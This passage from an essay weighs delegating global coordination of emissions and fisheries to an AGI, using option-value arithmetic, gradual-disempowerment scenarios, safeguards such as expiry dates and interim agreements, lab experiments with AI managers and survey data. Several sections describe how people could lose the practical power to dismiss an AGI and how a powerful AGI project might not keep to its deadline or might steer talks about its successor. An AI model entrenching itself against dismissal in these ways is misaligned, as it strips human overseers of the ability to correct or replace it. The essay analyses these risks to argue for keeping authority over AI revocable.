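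For emissions, however, the ability to leave is part of the problem, since each party would rather be outside a treaty than in it. A coordinator therefore has to stop people from opting out of the limit, but it doesn't have to stop them from changing who administers the limit while it stays in force. If the AGI's mandate covered only certain gases and fish stocks, people could still move between countries with different laws about everything else. They would lose very little of the value of being able to leave, whereas they would lose nearly all of it under an AGI with final authority over everything.

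### The price of not being able to go back

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to account for irreversible decisions. The standard example is whether to develop a piece of wilderness. If people will know more in ten years about what the wilderness is worth, developing it today gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value" or "quasi-option value."

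The same reasoning applies to an AGI. Suppose people delegate global coordination to it for two periods of ten years each. With probability 0.9 the arrangement works well and yields 10 in each period. With probability 0.1 it goes badly and yields −60 in each, perhaps because a well-meaning AGI's rules suit people much less than anyone expected. People find out whether it works well after the first period.

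The expected yield in one period is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 60) = 3, so an irrevocable delegation is worth 6 over two periods. If people can end the delegation, they do so after a bad first period and get 0 in the second instead of −60. The second period is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the total is 3 + 9 = 12.

Revocability may have a cost, however. A steel company might put off building a cleaner plant if it thought the next government would dismiss the AGI and scrap the cap. Suppose this reduces the yield in the good case from 10 to 8:

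| Form of delegation | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable, yielding 10 if it works | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Revocable, yielding 10 if it works | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Revocable, yielding 8 if it works | 1.2 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

The revocable form is still better, and it remains so until the yield in the good case drops below about 6.7.

This supports the continuity view, because it makes irreversibility a disadvantage like any other. An irrevocable AGI that yielded more than about 13.3 in the good case would be better than a revocable one that yielded 10. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way", so it doesn't rule the action out.

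Option value also affects when to start. If researchers could find out during the first period whether the AGI would work, without anyone delegating anything to it, waiting would yield 0 in the first period and 9 in the second, which is better than the 6 from delegating irrevocably at once. But if people could learn this only by trying the AGI, waiting would be worth just 3. Fisher and Hanemann accept that learning by doing strengthens the argument for doing something, though how much people have to do depends on the case. Letting an AGI run one fishery for ten years would teach people a good deal about fisheries, but less about how it would run the world.

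### Somebody has to do the judging

The calculation assumes that after the first period, somebody can tell whether things have gone badly and can do something about it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) states both conditions for delaying a project. The option to delay has value only if people will learn from waiting and will still be free to act on what they learn.

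Suppose people notice a bad outcome only 70 percent of the time, and manage to end the delegation in only 80 percent of those cases. They would then end a bad delegation 56 percent of the time. The revocable form that yields 8 would be worth about 5.8, slightly less than the irrevocable form.

The problem is worse if the people who judge the AGI depend on it for their facts and opinions. Their grandchildren might score an outcome at −6 that today's voters would score at −60, and nobody would be able to correct them. A continuity theorist can still assign this a probability and include it in today's calculation. That is a reasonable way to decide today, but people could still lose the ability to redo the calculation later, which is the loss the level test identifies.

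### How the power to dismiss could fade

People could lose the power to dismiss an AGI without ever agreeing to give up that power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without a coup or a plot by the machines. They argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need their work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials can't treat them too badly. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. If AI did most of the work, every state might become somewhat like these oil states. People could still vote, but they would have much less leverage over their governments.

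The simplest way for revocability to lapse is through dependence. After thirty years, the electricity grid, the carbon market and the fishing fleets might all rely on the AGI, so dismissing it would cause chaos for a while. Here is the original example again, with a cost for ending the delegation:

| Cost of ending the delegation | What people do if it goes badly | Value of the delegation |
|---|---|---|
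| 0 | End it | 12 |
| 20 | End it | 10 |
| 40 | End it | 8 |
| 80 | Keep it | 6 |

In the last row, people put up with −60 because ending the delegation would leave them even worse off. The delegation is worth exactly as much as the irrevocable one, although nobody has broken a promise and the treaty still allows people to dismiss the AGI at any time.

Mill described something similar in the Russian empire. The tsar could send any official to Siberia, but he couldn't govern without the officials or against their will. In other countries a revolution might put somebody new in charge, but he would give his orders to the same bureaucracy and little would change, because nobody else could do its work. Mill thought a more efficient bureaucracy made this problem worse, since it would attract all the most able people and leave nobody outside who could judge it. This is awkward for premise 4 of the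 continuity view, which favors using an AGI because it would be effective, since a more effective AGI would be harder to replace.

Competition could speed this up. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, which argues against building AGI soon, predicts that chief executives and generals will delegate more and more because their rivals do. It argues that the systems will eventually become as hard to turn off as the internet or capitalism.

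People would also lose skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in abilities that they think AI will soon take over. Britain had a mild version of this problem after it voted to leave the European Union in 2016. European institutions had negotiated its trade deals since 1973, so the government had very few experienced trade negotiators. In 2017 it hired a New Zealander, Crawford Falconer, as its chief trade negotiation adviser. Britain was able to take back a job it hadn't done for more than forty years, but it could hire someone from a country that had kept doing that job. If one AGI ran every country's fisheries, there might be no country left with experienced fishery managers to hire.

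Changes in what people want would be the hardest to notice. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems that write and select most of what people read and watch, and serve as their friends, advisers and therapists. An AGI coordinator could change what people want without spreading propaganda. Children who grew up with the quotas it issued every January might never think of setting one themselves.

A continuity theorist could ask what is wrong with that, since most people no longer make their own clothes and don't miss it. If people in a hundred years sincerely prefer to let an AGI set the quotas, they may be right. This is a fair reply if they have seen the alternatives and could choose one of them. If the AGI's rule produced the preference and removed the alternatives, the preference is no better evidence for the arrangement than the slave's staying was, for Mill, evidence for slavery.

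Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about many AI systems, which companies and states adopt because their competitors do. A single well-meaning AGI might behave differently. It could foresee the dependence and insist that human crews run the grid for a week every year. *Gradual Disempowerment* is also an argument about what could happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while governments still needed human workers, people would keep some of their leverage. But even if the scenario is unlikely, it shows that a dismissal clause isn't enough. It also suggests that people would need to spend money on staying able to use the clause, even during decades when the AGI was doing an excellent job.

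### Expiry dates, separate coordinators and interim arrangements

One safeguard is to make the mandate expire unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution and law lapse after about 19 years. He had calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead by then, and he argued that the earth belongs to the living. James Madison replied that this would throw property rights into confusion at the end of each term. Goertzel would give his AI Nanny 200 years, more than ten times Jefferson's limit.

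With an expiry date, the delegation ends unless people act to renew it, so public apathy can no longer keep the AGI in place. In 1811, the US Congress let the 20-year charter of the first national bank lapse, by a single vote in each house. State banks were there to take over some of its business, and when Congress regretted the decision, it chartered a second national bank in 1816. But an expiry date doesn't help much against dependence, because people who would lose 80 by ending the delegation will renew it every time.

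So something else has to be ready to take over from the AGI. Mill wanted to spread power as widely as efficiency allowed and to have a central body gather information and share it with everyone. Under this arrangement, an AGI would count the fish and publish the numbers, while national agencies would set the quotas and send out the patrol boats. This would probably be slower than letting the AGI do everything. In the two-period example, the delay is worth accepting if the good case still yields more than about 6.7 and the agencies could manage without the AGI.

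Another possibility is to use a separate AGI for each problem, such as carbon or fisheries. If there were five, each with an independent 10 percent chance of going badly, the chance that at least one did would be about 41 percent, but the chance that all five did would be only 1 in 100,000. People would therefore almost always have at least one working system to compare with any bad ones, and perhaps to replace them. This arrangement looks worthwhile unless the five are copies of one company's model, which would share the same faults.

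Kulveit and colleagues give a further reason for caution, which is that the state, the economy and the culture can make one another worse as well as keep one another in check. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to change both laws and attitudes. Checks can also shift a problem instead of solving it. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, people are safer from the market but more dependent on the state. Similarly, an AGI that people appointed to watch the other coordinators could become the one they couldn't dismiss.

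Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI systems rapidly improved one another, and the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it was in effect a world government, the project should preferably belong to a coalition of democratic countries. The coalition's agreement should be explicitly interim, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after a set number of years, because designing a good world government is very hard and people would do it better after more thought and with AGI's help.

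The note also recommends giving each country a fixed share of the votes, so that no country could seize power by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It adds that fixed shares could become very disproportionate over time, which is another reason to reopen the agreement. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and its conclusions as weakly held. The note argues only that the prospect of a world government makes these features more desirable, not that they are best overall.

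Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Countries set it up in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States a majority of the votes. Permanent agreements replaced these in 1973 and capped any member's share at 40 percent, so the strongest member gave up its control on roughly the agreed schedule. But the United States needed the other members, because international phone calls require a network in both countries. An AGI project that could disarm every other military, as the first one might according to the note, wouldn't need anyone in the same way, so keeping to the deadline would depend on the project's willingness to do so.

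Asking the AGI to help design its successor raises a similar difficulty. It might give excellent advice, but the discussion would partly be about its own future. An interim arrangement is still much better than a permanent one, especially if the countries outside the project keep enough power to insist on the deadline. The safest course would be to renegotiate early, before people forget how to manage without the AGI.

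### Climate damage is irreversible too

Refusing to delegate can also have irreversible consequences. Hunters killed the last known pair of great auks in 1844, and no later law could bring the species back. Arrow and Fisher developed the concept of option value partly to explain why people should be slow to destroy nature, so it would be odd to use the concept only to argue against a coordinator that might save some of it. But policies can have irreversible costs too. The OECD gives the example of investment in fishing fleets, since owners can't readily put a trawler to any other use.

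In the two-period example, waiting a period for researchers to study the AGI was worth 9. If waiting also brought a 20 percent chance of losing an ecosystem worth 50, which the AGI would have saved, waiting would be worth 9 − (0.2 × 50) = −1. Even the irrevocable delegation, worth 6, would then be better.

But the revocable delegation is still worth 12. The danger of irreversible damage is a reason to start soon. It is a reason to give up the power to stop only if a coordinator that people could dismiss would fail to prevent the damage, for instance because they would dismiss it as soon as the cap began to hurt them. Even then, they could make dismissal slow instead of impossible, just as the Montreal Protocol makes members wait before they can withdraw.

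The strongest case for an irrevocable AGI would be a threat to human survival, because extinction is also irreversible. If only an irrevocable AGI could prevent extinction, accepting one might leave later generations with more choices than refusing it would. Its supporters would have to show that neither a treaty nor a removable AGI could prevent it. This would be very hard to show for emissions and overfishing, which do most of their damage over decades and so usually leave time to replace a bad coordinator with a better one.

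## What experiments and surveys show

Nobody can run an experiment on an AGI that coordinates the world, but researchers have run small-scale tests of some of the dispute's claims about how people behave. Premise 4 of the continuity view assumes that a machine could get people to keep to limits better than they do now. Putting a number on lost autonomy assumes that people would accept some amount of compensation for it. Premise 5, that it doesn't matter who does the coordinating, is mostly a moral claim, but it would be easier to believe if people reacted the same way to human and artificial rulers.

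### A manager for the flower field

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from an online game in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). Groups of four players shared a pool of 200 units, described to them as a field of flowers. In each round a manager divided flowers from the pool among the players. Each player kept part of their share and returned the rest, and the game added 40 percent to what they returned. The pool could never hold more than 200 units, and it could not recover if it fell to zero.

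If the manager hands out the whole pool, it stays full only if the players keep no more than about 29 percent, because the 71 percent they return then grows back to 100 percent. Each player gets 50 units and can keep about 14 in every round. A player who keeps all 50 gets much more in that round, but the pool falls to 150, leaving less for everyone in the next.

Koster and colleagues first tried three fixed rules, with 40 groups under each. When the manager gave everyone equal shares, free-riders got as much as anyone else, and only 5 percent of groups finished the 40 rounds with all four players still taking part. When the manager gave shares in proportion to what each player had just returned, anyone who returned nothing in one round got nothing in any later round, and no group finished with all four players. Under a mixture of the two rules, 30 percent of groups finished with all four.

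The researchers then developed an AI system to be the manager. They used records of 537 earlier games to build neural networks that imitated human players, and trained the AI on these imitations, rewarding it for the total amount players kept over a whole game. When it managed 40 groups of real people, they took home about 150 percent more than under the proportional rule, the most productive of the three. The AI also spread the gains more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule.

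When players returned nothing, the AI typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full.

This supports the modest version of premise 4, because the AI got people to keep to a limit even though each of them could have gained by breaking it. But it only had to beat three crude formulas, and the players couldn't talk, vote or punish one another. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner found that laboratory groups did well when they could talk and choose their own penalties. Koster and colleagues left these options out to see what a manager could do without them, so the game doesn't show whether the AI would do better than people who govern themselves.

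The researchers also replaced the AI with a rule simple enough to explain to the players. The manager shares the flowers equally when the field is nearly full, and otherwise gives most of them to the players who returned the most. In a second test, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI, with less inequality. In a third, with 80 groups under each manager, players earned somewhat more under a retrained AI, but they said the simple rule was fairer and easier to understand, and that they would rather play under it again.

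Part of that preference may have come from the instructions, since players learned how the simple rule worked but were told only that the AI aimed to make them as much money as possible. Even so, the result fits Danaher's worry about decisions that nobody can follow, because Koster and colleagues say the AI's policy is hard to explain. It also suggests that people could get much of the benefit of a clever coordinator without being ruled by it. An AI could find a good rule, and people could then read it, argue about it and adopt it themselves, as Rousseau wanted them to do with his Legislator's drafts. Koster and colleagues want AI to inform human policymakers, not replace them.

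The 4,952 participants all came from Britain and the United States. The instructions called whatever ran the pool a "manager", so the game shows how people respond to an AI's decisions, but not how they would feel about having an AI in charge.

### Playing through an agent

Other experiments are closer to Krier's proposal, in which everyone has their own AI agent. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game that imitates climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose everything.

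If the six players split the target equally, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. So the group has a strong reason to reach the target, but each player would like the other five to pay for it.

Some participants played the game themselves. Others chose one of five simple programs to play all ten rounds for them, or set up their own, deciding, for instance, how much it should pay if the others had paid little in the previous round. In the final version, three people played alongside three programs.

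| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12 | 67% |
| Programs that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Programs that people set up | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation can help because it commits people to a plan. Someone who plays in person may stop paying when they suspect others are cheating, but someone who has sent a program can't change its instructions halfway through. Delegation in this game therefore helps by taking away the power to reconsider. In a permanent arrangement, losing that power would also be a drawback, because of the lost option value.

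The samples are too small to rely on. Programs reached the target in 20 of 23 groups and people in 8 of 12. If delegation made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the programs about one time in six. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, and the participants were mostly students in Brussels.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, was less encouraging. The researchers recruited 460 people online in groups of four, and each group had a 50 percent risk of losing everything if it missed a target of 80. At that risk, if nobody paid, each player would keep 20 on average, the same as if the group reached the target with equal payments, so a group could reasonably decide to gamble.

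Each group played the game twice, and people who had delegated could reprogram their agents before the second game. When players could pay only 0, 2 or 4 in a round, delegating groups paid more into the fund but didn't reach the target significantly more often. When they could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, 91 percent of the groups that played in person succeeded, and delegating groups did significantly worse. Those who delegated were more willing to pay something, but their programs tended to overshoot or undershoot, and group members shared the burden less equally.

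An AGI would presumably negotiate better than these programs, whose faults were mostly their owners' programming mistakes. But the follow-up removes most of the support the 2022 results seemed to give to the idea that delegation alone makes people cooperate. Neither experiment tested a coordinator that could give orders, since each program obeyed one player.

In the first study, most people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time, although delegating groups had reached the target more often. More were willing to delegate again if they had set up the program themselves. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 percent of the people thought humans had paid more than the programs, although the programs had paid very slightly more. Those groups included only 15 people, but if the pattern is real, people might blame an AGI coordinator for failures it hadn't caused.

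### What a decision is worth

People might want to play for themselves because they expect to do better or because they like deciding. The difference matters because one part of Growiec's argument treats control only as a means to other things.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment that separates the value people place on deciding for its own sake from the value they place on the outcomes it brings. Pairs of people had to choose a project that could succeed or fail. Whoever held the right to decide chose the project and how much costly effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. One of the pair, the principal, began with the right and stated the minimum effort she would accept from the other, the agent, in order to hand it over. The agent chose an effort without knowing this minimum and got the right if the effort met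 it, so the principal had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

Her answer produces two gambles that she should find equally good, one in which she makes the decision and one in which the agent makes it with the least effort she would accept. The researchers later offered her the same gambles without a decision to make or delegate, and asked what certain sum she would take instead of each. Suppose she would take 100 points instead of the first and 117 instead of the second. If she cared only about money, she would have delegated once the agent's effort made the second gamble worth 100. She required 117, so making the decision herself was worth 17 points to her. Her attitude to risk doesn't explain the difference, because the same person values both gambles.

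Bartling and colleagues report that a large majority of their subjects valued making the decision beyond what it could earn them. On average, subjects would give up control only for a gamble worth about 17 percent more than the one they controlled. The doctoral thesis *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023) provides some evidence that people who valued decision rights for their own sake tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination and, where they stood to lose money, for not having others interfere. Dislike of paternalism was not a significant motive. If that holds more widely, promising that an AGI won't be patronising would do little to make people accept it.

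The experiment supports the continuity view by suggesting that the term for lost autonomy in the formula for when a limit is worth having represents something real, since people do trade control for money. It also counts against Krook's premise that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, at least as a description of what people will accept in a laboratory. If people put the same premium on every decision, a coordinator that raised their income by 150 percent compared with the best fixed rule, as Koster's did, would easily be worth having.

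But there is no reason to think the premium stays the same as people give up more decisions. Someone who works an hour's overtime for £20 may not be willing to sell every hour of the rest of her life at that price. Suppose a person would give up the first of ten decisions for 1 unit, the second for 2, the third for 4, and so on, doubling each time. She would want 1,023 units to give up all ten. A researcher who bought only the first decision and assumed the others had the same price would estimate the total at 10.

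A continuity theorist could accept the figure of 1,023, because it is still a price. But suppose the person would sell the first five decisions at these prices and refuse to sell the last five at any price, because they were the minimum she needed to govern her own life. The researcher would still observe a price of 1 for the first decision. Both views therefore predict that people will sell small amounts of control, so finding that they do supports the continuity view only for small stakes.

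The subjects also gave up a choice about only one project and kept the power to decide which choices to give up later. Each decision belonged to one person, so the design could not measure the value of a country's power to make its own laws, which may be worth more or less than the sum of what its citizens would charge for their votes.

### A thermostat limit, recommended or required

People can dislike being made to do something even if they would happily have done it anyway. In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 3,306 people in Germany during the Covid pandemic. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed with, for example, "foregoing the use of a car in city centres". They answered once for a voluntary measure that the government strongly recommended, and once for a ban "introduced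 and checked by the government".

Sixty-three percent of respondents agreed with keeping their living room at or below 21 degrees Celsius if this was voluntary, but only 25 percent agreed if the government enforced it. The share who didn't agree at all rose from 11 to 43 percent. Enforced limits on meat, short flights, cars in city centres and products with large carbon footprints also got less agreement than voluntary ones. The average drop was about 50 percent larger than for Covid measures such as masks and vaccination.

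These answers show whether people would be happy to change their own behaviour, but not how many would vote for the policy or obey it. They still suggest that an enforcer has to make up for some of the willing cooperation it destroys.

Among people who were convinced that masks and travel limits were effective, agreement was higher when the government enforced them. An AGI that could accurately predict what a car ban would achieve might therefore increase support for enforcing one, though Schmelz and Bowles can't tell whether the belief causes the agreement. A keen driver may decide that car bans don't work because he hates the idea of one. For meat and room temperature, people resisted enforcement however effective they thought the measure was and however much they trusted public institutions. Better forecasts probably wouldn't make them accept an AGI's enforcement in these areas.

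Mother Jones (2026) reports that Bowles and Schmelz think some mandates work, such as those on seat belts and smoking. Bowles would sometimes make harmful activities more expensive instead of restricting them, because people "don't feel like they are being controlled by a higher price". This fits the case for having an AGI administer prices instead of bans, although none of the ten policies in the survey was a price.

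The continuity view can accept all of this. People resent limits set by governments they elected, so resentment of an AGI's limits wouldn't by itself be a sign of anything new. But Schmelz and Bowles compared two ways for the same government to promote the same behaviour, so they didn't test premise 5, which is about changing the ruler. To test that, researchers could describe the same enforced thermostat limit to everyone, telling half that parliament had set it and half that an AI had. They could also run Koster's flower game with the simple rule throughout and change only who the players thought the manager was. If people objected more to the AI, the label alone would explain the difference.

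### What people tell pollsters

A survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public involvement in decisions about AI, comes closer to that comparison. For the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the organisation asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like community decisions to be handled. Few chose to have someone else decide on their behalf, and fewer chose an AI for this (3.7 percent) than a human (8.4 percent). Almost half (49.7 percent) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

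The project also asked people to suppose that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans. Even then, 65.8 percent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence. These phrasings follow the project's summary of its questions. A popular explanation was that "we humans are the ones affected" and the AI isn't, which is close to Rousseau's idea that lawmakers should live under their own laws.

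Yet 36.6 percent of people in the same round agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Many of them evidently didn't want it to make those decisions. These views are consistent if they accept Estlund's point that being right doesn't give anyone authority over others.

Support for this statement seems fairly stable. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, agreement rises slightly over three rounds between March and August 2025. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports agreement of nearly 38 percent in the fourth round, about the same as in the ninth.

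The project's best-known finding has been reported as two different claims. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes the result as 58 percent trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusting elected officials to do so. The second version doesn't show how many people trusted the chatbot more. It implies only that between 30 and 58 percent trusted the chatbot but not the officials, depending on how far the two groups overlapped.

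Trusting a chatbot is also very different from wanting to be governed by one. A person can close a chatbot that gives bad advice. Only about 34 percent of people in the index trusted the companies that make chatbots, and that low trust could extend to the makers of an AGI coordinator.

Participants in these surveys had reliable internet access and were recruited through a paid-research website. In the ninth round, 67 percent were under 35, and the Collective Intelligence Project says that the round isn't a nationally representative poll. Older people and those who rarely go online might well answer differently.

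Official surveys cover fewer countries but use national samples. In the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), which covers 33 countries, more than four in ten people think AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer expect adequate safeguards. The detailed figures are in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). People considered how government agencies might use AI in future and answered the question "how confident are you that they will achieve the following outcomes?" on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the average shares who answered 6 or more:

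| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final authority in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Thirty-five percent weren't confident of any of the six. On human authority, 36 percent lacked confidence, almost as many as were confident. As many as a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so some of these opinions may be easy to change.

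People seem more willing to believe that AI will be useful than that it will be fair or open. A defender of the discontinuity view would expect roughly this, with people having some confidence in the machine's competence but less in the terms on which they would live under it. But the OECD asked about government agencies that use AI, so a low score may reflect distrust of the agency. People who trusted their government more were also more optimistic about its use of AI.

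### Half an hour under a manager

The flower game took between 15 and 35 minutes, and a full pool of 200 units was worth £1.60. Players had volunteered, knew roughly when the game would end, and could leave by closing a browser window. They depended on the manager for a small bonus, not for food or electricity. Bartling's subjects kept control of all their decisions outside the experiment.

Larger sums would make the results more convincing, but the arrangement would still be temporary. Researchers could measure how much people value revocability by letting groups vote on whether to keep the right to dismiss their manager, and recording how much extra money they wanted for giving it up. That would be useful, but participants would know that they would be free of the manager by the end of the day.

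Surveys avoid this limit because pollsters can ask about any arrangement, however permanent. But people's answers may change once they have lived under the arrangement, and approval is a poor guide to whether a rule is justified. In 1958, only 4 percent of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people, but that didn't justify the state laws against it. Likewise, if 90 percent of people favoured a permanent AGI coordinator, the other 10 percent and everyone born later could still ask what gave it authority over them.
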